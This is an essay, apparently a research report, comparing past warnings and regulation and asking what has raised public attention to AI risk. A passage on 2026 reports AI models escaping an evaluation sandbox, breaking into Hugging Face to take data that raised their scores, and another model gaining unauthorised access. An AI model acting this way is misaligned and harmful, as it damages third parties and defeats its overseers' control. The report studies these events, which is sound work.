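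In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode combined lobbying records with estimates of how the Waxman–Markey bill would change each company's value. They calculated that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. Companies that expected to gain from the bill spent more on lobbying, but those that expected to lose lobbied more effectively, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. If the odds were anywhere near 42%, Skocpol goes too far in calling the insider approach almost impossible. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) adds that most American bills fail anyway, so one failure needs no special explanation.

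Skocpol's comparison is still useful, but it involves only two bills, and they differed in more than how their supporters were organised. Health reform gave people insurance and had been a Democratic goal for decades, whereas the climate bill mostly raised prices. The safest conclusion is that bargaining with business didn't produce a climate law by itself. It is much less certain that adding a national network would have produced one.

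### American climate law after 2010

Congress passed no new law, so the EPA regulated greenhouse gases under an existing one. In 2009 it had formally found that these gases endanger public health, and in 2010 it issued the first national limits on greenhouse gases from new cars. It later set limits for power plants, although courts blocked some of them. In August 2022 Congress passed its largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, through the procedure that Romm had wanted for the earlier bill. The act offered about $370 billion, mostly in subsidies for clean energy, but set no overall limit on emissions. It passed the Senate by one vote, and Congress removed many of the subsidies in 2025.

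On 12 February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding and repealed every greenhouse gas limit on road vehicles (EPA, *Final Rule*, 2026). In September it announced the repeal of most carbon limits on power plants and proposed repealing the rest (EPA, 2026). Opponents have sued over both decisions, but no court had given a final ruling by 8 December (Johansson, *GHG Standards Repeal*, 2026). The United States left the Paris Agreement in January and is due to leave the 1992 convention in 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). Some states limit emissions themselves, but the country still has no national cap 38 years after Hansen testified.

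### Financial derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as an interest rate or a bond. In the 1990s banks traded huge numbers of them privately, or "over the counter", where regulators could see little. Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), thought this was dangerous. On 7 May 1998 her agency published a paper asking whether the market needed new rules. The contracts had a face value of $29 trillion, according to the teaching case *Lessons Learned*. The paper changed no existing rule, according to the CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*.

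The opposition came from inside the government as well as from banks. Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* reports that before the paper appeared, Lawrence Summers of the Treasury telephoned Born to say that he had 13 bankers in his office and that she would cause the worst financial crisis since the Second World War. Within hours of publication, the treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, the Federal Reserve chairman, Alan Greenspan, and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Arthur Levitt, publicly objected. In July, Born (1998) warned a House committee in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* that a bill to restrain her agency would stop it from acting even in an emergency.

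Two months later Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve arranged for 14 banks to rescue it with $3.6 billion. Few voters had lost money or knew what a derivative was, so the near-collapse was not the focusing event that Born needed. That October, Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from issuing new rules on these contracts, and Born left office the following year. In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, the biggest change to the field's main law in 25 years, according to Jickling's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2003). The act put most privately traded derivatives beyond the CFTC's reach, as the campaign group Better Markets (2025) explains.

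The crash of 2008 ended the delay. The insurer AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage bonds without enough money to pay the claims, and the government committed $182 billion to save it. In July 2010, 12 years after Born's paper, the Dodd–Frank Act required traders to report their deals and to put many derivatives through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and demand collateral from both. Gary Gensler, who had supported the 2000 act as a Treasury official, by then ran Born's old agency and wrote many of the rules.

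An official inquiry in 2011 called the 2000 act a key turning point on the way to the crisis, though one dissenting member, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy instead. Born only asked questions in her paper, and the type of contract that ruined AIG was still rare in 1998, so nobody can say whether her rules would have covered it. Even so, the case is a serious problem for anyone who wants to leave technical policy to experts and officials. Born was both an expert and an official, but better-connected officials and the banks defeated her while the public wasn't watching.

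### What separates early rules from late ones

The table compares all eight cases, with the year of the warning in brackets. Several entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | Visible victims | Public salience | Organised opposition | Affordable substitute | Ready proposal | Official champion | Years from warning to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (1974) | No | High in the 1970s, modest by 1987 | Strong | Yes for sprays, later for other uses | Yes | Yes | 4 to US spray ban, 13 to treaty |
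| Fallout (1957) | Few | High | Strong | Yes, underground tests | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Thalidomide (1961) | Yes, babies | Low until July 1962, then very high | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under 1 |
| Recombinant DNA (1974) | No | Moderate | Weak against guidelines, strong against a law | Yes, weakened bacteria | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Leaded petrol, US (1925) | Yes, workers | High at first, then low | Strong | Yes, but industry denied it | Yes, a ban | Not until the 1970s | 48 |
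| Asbestos, Britain (1898) | Yes, workers | Low until the 1970s | Strong by 1931 | Not for many uses at first | Partial | Inspectors with little power | 33 to factory rules, 101 to full ban |
| Climate, US (1988) | Few | Moderate, with peaks | Strong | Costly until the 2010s | Yes | Yes | 22 to car limits, since repealed; no national cap |
| Derivatives, US (1998) | None until 2008 | Very low until 2008 | Strong | Yes, clearing houses | No, only questions | Yes, but overruled | 12 |

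Who the victims are may explain the difference better than whether there are visible victims or organised opposition. Parents could imagine their own baby harmed by thalidomide, but most newspaper readers in 1930 did not work with asbestos. Visible victims don't explain the difference, because ozone and recombinant DNA had none when the first rules arrived, while workers died of lead and asbestos for decades. Organised opposition doesn't explain it either, because industry or government agencies fought nearly every rule.

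All four early cases had a ready proposal and an official champion, so both may be necessary. They aren't sufficient, since the climate bill also had both. A champion also needs enough power to act. Frances Kelsey could withhold approval of thalidomide on her own authority, whereas Born's opponents could go to Congress to have her authority removed.

Affordable substitutes were generally available where rules came early and missing where they came late. All four early rules let people carry on at low cost, for example by using roll-on deodorant or testing underground. For most of the period, there was no such substitute for fossil fuels, or for asbestos in many of its uses. Leaded petrol was an exception, because an alternative existed in 1925 but made no difference until car makers had their own reason to want one.

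Public attention that lasted long enough or came at the right moment also distinguishes the early cases from the others. In three of the four early cases, the public was alarmed shortly before the rule. The exception was recombinant DNA, which faced the least resistance. Attention to leaded petrol faded before independent scientists had any data, and attention to derivatives came only after the crash.

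The table leaves out who produces the evidence, which may matter as much as any factor it lists. University chemists discovered the threat to ozone, and volunteers collected the baby teeth. In the lead and asbestos cases, the industry paid for much of the research or tried to suppress it, and banks knew far more than regulators about their own trades. AI is closer to the late cases in this respect, though companies have published some alarming findings about their own models.

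### Limits of the comparison

Eight cases can't settle which factor matters most. Six factors, each either present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. The cases also influenced one another. The 1976 court ruling on lead helped shape the 1977 wording of the Clean Air Act, which the EPA later used against CFCs and greenhouse gases. DuPont fought over both lead and ozone, so its managers already had experience when the second dispute began.

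The length of each delay depends on which warning it is counted from. The climate delay would be 23 years longer if counted from 1965, when government advisers warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide. The wait for asbestos rules in factories would be one year instead of 33 if counted from the 1930 report.

All eight cases are also famous, and historians remember Born mainly because the crash came. An official who warned about a market that never collapsed would not be in the table. Henderson's 1925 warning about lead now looks right, but he had almost no data on low doses, and a careful reader of the evidence could have sided with the committee.

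Some warnings have been wrong. In 1976 American health officials feared a deadly flu epidemic and vaccinated about 45 million people. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine was linked to several hundred cases of a paralysing illness. The following year regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused tumours in rats. Public protests led Congress to block the ban, and scientists later concluded that the tumours arose in a way that doesn't apply to humans.

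Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reviewed 88 supposed false alarms and judged that only four, including those two, were truly false alarms. In many of the others, the danger was real or the science was still unsettled. This suggests that critics of regulation exaggerate how often experts raise false alarms, but it doesn't show how often a new warning turns out to be right. Estimating that would require recording warnings as experts make them and following them all, including the forgotten ones.

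## What has raised public attention to AI risk since 2023

Many people who follow AI think that events and company insiders have drawn the public's attention to its risks, while academics who gave similar warnings for years had little effect. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that earlier warnings failed to catch on, that accidents and startling technical results in 2026 made the public more receptive, and that one employee's resignation then caused fear of AI to spread rapidly. Lambert, an AI researcher, considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how far the idea has spread.

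### Focusing events and the people who interpret them

Thomas Birkland's research on disasters supports part of this view. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. According to Birkland's *After Disaster*, public outrage at the damage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over an oil spill law. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. Television could show the seabirds killed by the spill but not the small release of radiation from the plant.

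Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that, in Birkland's model, attention to a disaster depends partly on the deaths and damage, how widely they spread, how much the media report, how many people speak up about the issue, and what they think of existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, although both can kill many people. A well-organised group of scientists and engineers uses each earthquake to argue for safer buildings. No equally strong group exists for hurricanes, and after them Congress hears mostly about relief money.

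This suggests that events need someone to interpret them. Birkland (1998) adds in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a disaster. If an AI system broke into a company's computers, its developer might blame a software flaw, a security engineer might blame a badly built test environment, and a safety researcher might call it a loss of control. Each explanation would lead to a different law or to no law at all.

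### Open letters and statements

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No leading company paused. In early April, YouGov found that 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause, though most of them had probably never considered one before the survey.

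The extinction statement followed on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, kept it to one sentence so that people who disagreed about policy could still sign. Hundreds of academics signed, but so did Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is therefore a poor test of academic communication, because much of the news was that executives had agreed their own products might contribute to human extinction.

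Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, judged that the statement had attracted more public and media attention than any similar effort. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. But Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both letters and after the Bletchley Park summit, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero.

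Search data can miss much of the public's attention. Google's public charts show searches as a share of the highest point, so a value "near zero" is low compared with a later peak but could still represent many searches. Someone who heard about the statement on the radio might also have searched for Altman's name instead, or not searched at all.

The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Between the two surveys, millions of people tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the danger, and both letters appeared. Nobody knows how much of the rise came from the letters. The figure then stayed almost level, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, despite two more years of expert warnings.

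The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to inform the public about threats to human survival, uses a stricter measure of awareness. It asks people to name the events most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, without giving them a list, and counts how many mention AI. In its first American survey, about 7% did. In April 2023, after the pause letter, about 12% did. The samples were small, so chance may explain some of the rise.

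That same month, YouGov asked Americans directly whether they were concerned that AI could end the human race, and 46% said they were, roughly four times the share who raised the fear unprompted. YouGov's figure was 43% in mid-2025, which gives no sign that the fear had spread.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a third statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon signed it, as did more than 100,000 other people within weeks. Yet only 7% of American voters considered AI a priority that December. There is no comparable figure from before the statement, but the statement can't have raised that share by more than a few points.

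### Books, films and online video

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out a month before the third statement and three months before the December poll. Even a bestseller reaches few people directly. If the book had sold 200,000 copies, fewer than one in 1,000 of the roughly 260 million American adults would have bought one. A book like this has to reach most people through the interviews its authors give and the influential people who read it.

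Films can reach far more people. Around 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, in November 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among the films that made an issue more prominent in people's minds. They add that it had an advantage over any film about AI, because viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

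No film about AI has had a comparable audience, but President Joe Biden watched one, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, at Camp David in the summer of 2023. Its villain is a rogue AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden more to worry about. Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. He had already met scientists and seen fake AI images of himself, so the film was at most a small influence.

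The most successful online videos also adapted other people's work. In July 2025 the YouTube channel AI in Context released a dramatised account of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and several co-authors. Millions of people watched it. Vice-President JD Vance had already said in an interview that he had read the scenario. But as with the book, the size of the audience doesn't show whether the warning changed what people wanted from politicians. No survey seems to have compared viewers with similar people who didn't watch.

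### The search response to chatbot suicides

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life after months of conversation. Newspapers around the world covered the case. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI regulation" then rose well above zero for the first time. The lawsuit apparently increased these searches more than statements by hundreds of experts had.

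Like the campaign against facial recognition, the case had an identifiable victim, a company to blame and people demanding change. Parents could also easily imagine the same thing happening at home.

The timing isn't conclusive, because other AI regulation news came out that month. New European rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. Colorado's legislature delayed the state's AI law in a special session in late August, and the pro-industry network Leading the Future announced its $100 million. Trippenbach and several co-authors also work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and their paper argues for the near-harm framing that this result supports.

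People who search for "AI regulation" after reading about a suicide may want age limits for chatbots and have no opinion on superintelligence. It is also unclear whether the interest lasted, since AI was still a priority for so few voters in December. A small minority of people who are curious for a week can cause a sharp rise in searches.

### From the Hugging Face attack to a resignation

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos had gained unauthorised access during internal use. The researcher involved found out when the model emailed him while he was having lunch in a park. A more serious case became public on 16 July, when the AI company Hugging Face announced that an unusually automated attacker had spent a weekend moving through its systems. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out.

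*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software. The company had cut them off from the internet except for an internal service that supplied approved software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, used it to enter other OpenAI systems and from there reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, broke in and took information that raised their scores.

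Nobody was hurt, so by the standard of deaths and damage the incident was a weak focusing event. Much of its significance came from experts' interpretations, which differed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called it a wake-up call about losing control of powerful systems. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, put more weight on ordinary security, pointing out that an environment connected to a download service was never truly sealed, whereas nuclear plants often physically isolate their systems. An OpenAI employee told Booth that similar incidents had been happening inside the company for some time.

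On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published the letter on pacing AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. On 26 August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. But AI was still not a leading issue for voters in August.

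On Tuesday, 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*, and Kokotajlo happened to appear on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, soon replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet for the problem. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

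On Wednesday, 9 September, Coxon gave Axios an interview about the pressure to cut corners in a race. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had given up his shares in Anthropic to leave.

By Thursday, 10 September, Coxon's thread had passed 100 million views. That day, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually opposes regulation, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

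On Friday, 11 September, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI favoured a coordinated slowdown with its rivals, and he hinted that talks had begun, according to Kahn's *Push for AI regulation mounts* (2026).

On Saturday, 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Altman, who had backed the idea the day before, also agreed. He later said that pacing did not mean stopping.

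On Sunday, 13 September, the thread reached 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). Kahn wrote that by Tuesday, warnings from AI employees had dominated the global news for a week and President Trump was dismissing them as a conspiracy.

The first reason *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives for slowing down is that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second is the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. The essay relies on METR's description of how the agents behaved and urges every company to act as though the attack had been its own.

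### Why this warning spread

More senior people had made Coxon's argument before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier resignations or joint warnings since 2023. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and his post complaining that safety had come second to products drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million views in two days. Coxon's thread had roughly 28 times as many views as Leike's post. However, a view on X means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several.

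Lichtenberg points to two differences in the response. Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly confirmed what Coxon wrote, and politicians from both parties took it up within 48 hours. Kahn adds that the July attack and people's own experience with AI agents had made a loss of control easier to believe. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave business reporters a reason to cover the story. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, also thinks the audience had changed rather than the message.

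These explanations are plausible, but people proposed them after the thread had spread. Lambert thinks nobody involved expected it to spread so far. Luck, such as the podcast on the same day, could also explain much of why this warning succeeded among several similar ones. The case fits Birkland's account fairly well, because an event prepared the audience and an insider told people what to conclude from it, but it doesn't prove that the event was necessary.

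### Polls before and after September

A good comparison needs the same question asked before and after 8 September, and Navigator's question about priorities comes closest. The share of voters who picked AI rose by four points in the eight months to August (about half a point a month), and then by ten points in the two months to October (five points a month). The midterm campaign and local fights over data centres peaked in the same weeks, so we can't attribute the whole rise to the warnings.

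Public concern was already high, but it is harder to say how much it grew. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, around 60% of people in several polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI, a share that held steady during 2025. In mid-September 2026, a similar share, 63%, saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but the pollsters had asked different questions. Hashim and colleagues report that in the later poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought this outcome almost certain. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

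*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A week later, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Trump's attacks may have widened the gap between the parties, but these polls can't show that without earlier figures for each party. Most Republicans thought development was too fast even after Trump had told them that the warnings were a conspiracy.

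### Whether the companies wanted publicity or favourable rules

Critics replied within days that the warnings served the companies. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a technology powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds worth an enormous investment. It uses the term "criti-hype", which the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that repeats an industry's exaggerated claims. It accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but argues that fear of extinction distracts people from the damage AI already does. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, also attributes the extinction story to the industry. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, goes further and describes a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic.

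Critics also accused the companies of wanting rules that would suit them. David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, told Amodei and Altman that they could slow down without anyone's permission. If they demanded regulation first, he wrote, people would know it was a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, or an "election-season psyop". The political communication scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race, was about to sell shares and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Slowing every company down would help whichever one was ahead.

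Some facts are hard to reconcile with these charges. Coxon gave up shares that would have gained value from a successful sales pitch. Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, partly because of safety concerns about its latest models, though he also hinted that the business wasn't ready. Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic whether or not competitors did the same. He also asked governments to require this of competitors, which a company seeking an advantage would do too.

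Lambert's explanation seems the most likely for the resignation itself. Coxon or his allies probably told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the news, as campaigners normally do, but they didn't need a secret plan with the companies. Executives then had both sincere and commercial reasons to respond. Their motives don't show whether the danger is real. To judge that, outsiders need evidence that doesn't depend on a company's claims.

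The charges persuaded only some of the public. Hashim and colleagues cite polling in which 60% of voters and 65% of swing voters thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. This weakens the earlier suggestion that people discount a seller's warnings about its own product, at least once the seller's employees repeat them.

### An experiment with ordinary news coverage

All the evidence so far compares attention before and after an event, so it can't show how much the media created public interest and how much they followed it. King (2018) discussed this difficulty in a lecture, *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*.

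King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, solved this problem by deciding at random when stories would appear. Forty-eight American news outlets, most of them small, agreed to take part between 2014 and 2016. For each test, a few outlets wrote articles on a subject the researchers had approved, within a broad policy area such as immigration or jobs. The researchers picked two weeks in which they expected similar news and tossed a coin to decide when the articles would run. They then compared how many people discussed the policy area on Twitter in each week.

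The articles produced 13,166 extra posts over the week, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume. That implies about 21,000 posts on a normal day and 147,000 in a normal week, so discussion over the whole week rose by about 9%. This is a large effect for a handful of small outlets. It was similar among different groups of people, and opinion in the posts shifted by about two percentage points towards the views expressed in the articles.

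The result is evidence that drawing attention doesn't require a disaster or an insider. Academics who persuaded several outlets to cover AI risk in the same week might get people talking about it. But people who post about politics are not typical voters, and posting about an issue doesn't mean they will vote on it or call a legislator. The experiment measured a single week, while AI would have to stay prominent for months to affect an election. It also used policy areas that Americans already argued about, and AI risk was hardly one of them in 2023.

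### What academic work contributed indirectly

Academics may have helped to shape the people who disclosed the Hugging Face attack and resigned from Anthropic, though they did neither themselves. Amodei trained as a scientist at Princeton. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, when he and five other researchers from companies and universities wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. John Schulman, who co-wrote the paper, signed the employees' letter ten years later.

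That paper also shows how research can help people understand an incident. It described "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. When OpenAI's models broke into another company to improve their test results, experts already had a name for the behaviour and a reason to expect more of it. Without this concept, reporters might have treated the attack as an ordinary data breach.

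Some of the best evidence that ideas have influence comes from their critics. Jacobin traces the insiders' fears to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued at Oxford that a very capable machine could have goals its makers never intended and would resist being switched off. The magazine argues that Bostrom mistakes a pattern in a machine's behaviour for a real goal, but it accepts that his argument shaped the industry. Critics also rely on academics, since the term "criti-hype" came from a scholar at Virginia Tech.

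Researchers outside the companies can also supply evidence. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the employees' letter with results from two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym. She wrote that the results showed AI agents finding and exploiting flaws in real software. Much of the other outside evidence came from METR and Apollo Research, which are not universities, so only some of the outside evidence is academic in the usual sense.

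There is also evidence against a large academic role. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when Bengio, Russell and thousands of others asked for one, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He changed his mind because of faster progress and an incident. People who already fear AI may also look for Bostrom's book, in which case reading it didn't cause their fear.

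Several kinds of study could measure the academic contribution. Training programmes in AI safety turn away many applicants, so researchers could compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, to see which group was more likely to sign letters or report incidents later. They could also search news articles to find when journalists began using terms such as "reward hacking" from papers, and whether incidents that fitted a known concept got more coverage than equally serious ones that didn't. Pollsters could describe the Hugging Face attack to everyone in a sample, add a researcher's explanation for a random half, and then ask everyone to rank AI against other issues. Researchers could use King's method to test whether articles by academics start as much discussion as articles by former employees.

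Interviews with insiders would also help, but only if researchers recorded their views early. Someone who resigned in September 2026 may remember a paper as decisive because it later proved relevant, or forget a lecture that first made the danger seem real.

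## Which messages about AI risk move people

In 2025 a lawsuit over a teenager's death prompted online searches about AI regulation, and in 2026 a researcher's blunt warning about human survival dominated the news for a week. Campaigners disagree about which to imitate. A near-harm framing presents AI risk through harms people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs or danger to children, while an extinction framing presents it as a threat to human survival or human control.

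Supporters of near-harm framing think most people act on problems that affect their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction were publicized for three years after ChatGPT's release but did not produce a mass movement. They expect worry about jobs and children to mobilize more people, and they think the resulting laws could also reduce the larger dangers.

Supporters of extinction framing, such as MIRI and ControlAI, want the danger described plainly and think ordinary people can understand the warning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it.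 This is weak evidence, because only 89 people answered both surveys, they had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. It also shows only a change in belief, and people who become more worried may not go on to call a legislator.

### How the message test worked

The main evidence for near-harm framing is a message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran online with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The test used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling, judged by how likely each was to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

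Each person answered 15 questions that showed four messages each, for a total of 60 appearances. With 18 messages in the pool, each one appeared about 3.3 times per person (60 ÷ 18), or roughly 3,540 times across the whole sample. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. If people picked a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times, its score would be (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,540, or about 0.17. A negative score means that people picked the message as worst more often than best. A theme's score is the average of its three messages' scores.

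The message about jobs ranked first, the one about children also did well, and the one about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. People picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst more often than as best, and existential risk ranked last overall. In the detailed results, it ranked last or second-last for most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it came last "across all demographics" is slightly too strong.

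### Why a low rank doesn't mean a message fails

MaxDiff stops people from calling every message important, as they can on a rating scale. But every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores balance around zero. Some themes would score below zero even if all six moved people to act, and one would rank first even if none did. The test had no control group that read nothing or read about something else, so it can't show whether any of the messages works at all.

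Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality. Without it, the theme averaged zero. A better or worse message about extinction could have shifted that theme's average just as much. The sample of people was big enough to rank these 18 messages fairly reliably, so the greater uncertainty is about how other messages on the same themes would score.

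Respondents also only predicted what would make them act, and the researchers' focus groups suggest that the winning theme, jobs, might not. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Ruth, the bus driver whose daughter is training as a paralegal, would probably pick a message about jobs every time it appeared, yet she has never called her congressman.

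When the test took place, loss of control was still a prediction. Nine months later, OpenAI disclosed a real example, in which its models had broken into Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have repeated the test since, so its ranking may be out of date.

### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why messages about extinction might put people off. One comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they relieve the anxiety by dismissing the reminder or clinging to what they already believe. On this account, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets readers' attention and then makes them defensive.

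People also underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and this limit doubles every four months. After two years it has doubled six times, to 64 hours. Someone who expected it to grow by an hour every four months would guess seven. A scenario in which AI overtakes humanity within a few years sounds like fiction to that person.

They also point to the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they can connect it to themselves. Parents can relate more easily to the thought of losing a child than to an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through.

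The researchers acknowledge that they inferred all this from work on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI. Their message test couldn't provide any because the themes differed in many ways. Testing the first explanation would require pairs of messages that differed only in whether they mentioned death.

The ranking counts against that explanation. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, and messages about children reminded people in focus groups of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, another teenager who took his own life. Both themes ranked above inequality, which has much less to do with death. The theory is also in doubt. For *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues had 21 laboratories repeat a classic experiment on reminders of death and did not find the effect, though defenders of the theory dispute the analysis. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015),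 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages generally change attitudes and behaviour. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger, which many warnings about AI leave out.

Most Americans now tell pollsters that they believe in the danger of AI, so disbelief can't be the main obstacle. Misjudging exponential growth would explain only why some people don't believe in it.

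Personal reference fits the results best, since jobs and children are close to most people's lives. But closeness is evidently not enough to make a message effective, because inequality and mental health are also close to many people's lives and both ranked below weapons of mass destruction.

### How people can fear extinction and rank it last

By autumn 2026 the polls seemed to contradict the message test. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a *Politico* poll from that September in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, including 20% who called it significant and 17% who called it almost certain.

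Both findings can be true because the pollsters asked about one fear, while the message test compared several. For the same reason, voters could call AI a major factor in the midterms and still put it last on a list. The events of 2026 aren't needed to explain the difference, since around the time of the message test, 53% of Americans in a poll covered by Android Central thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

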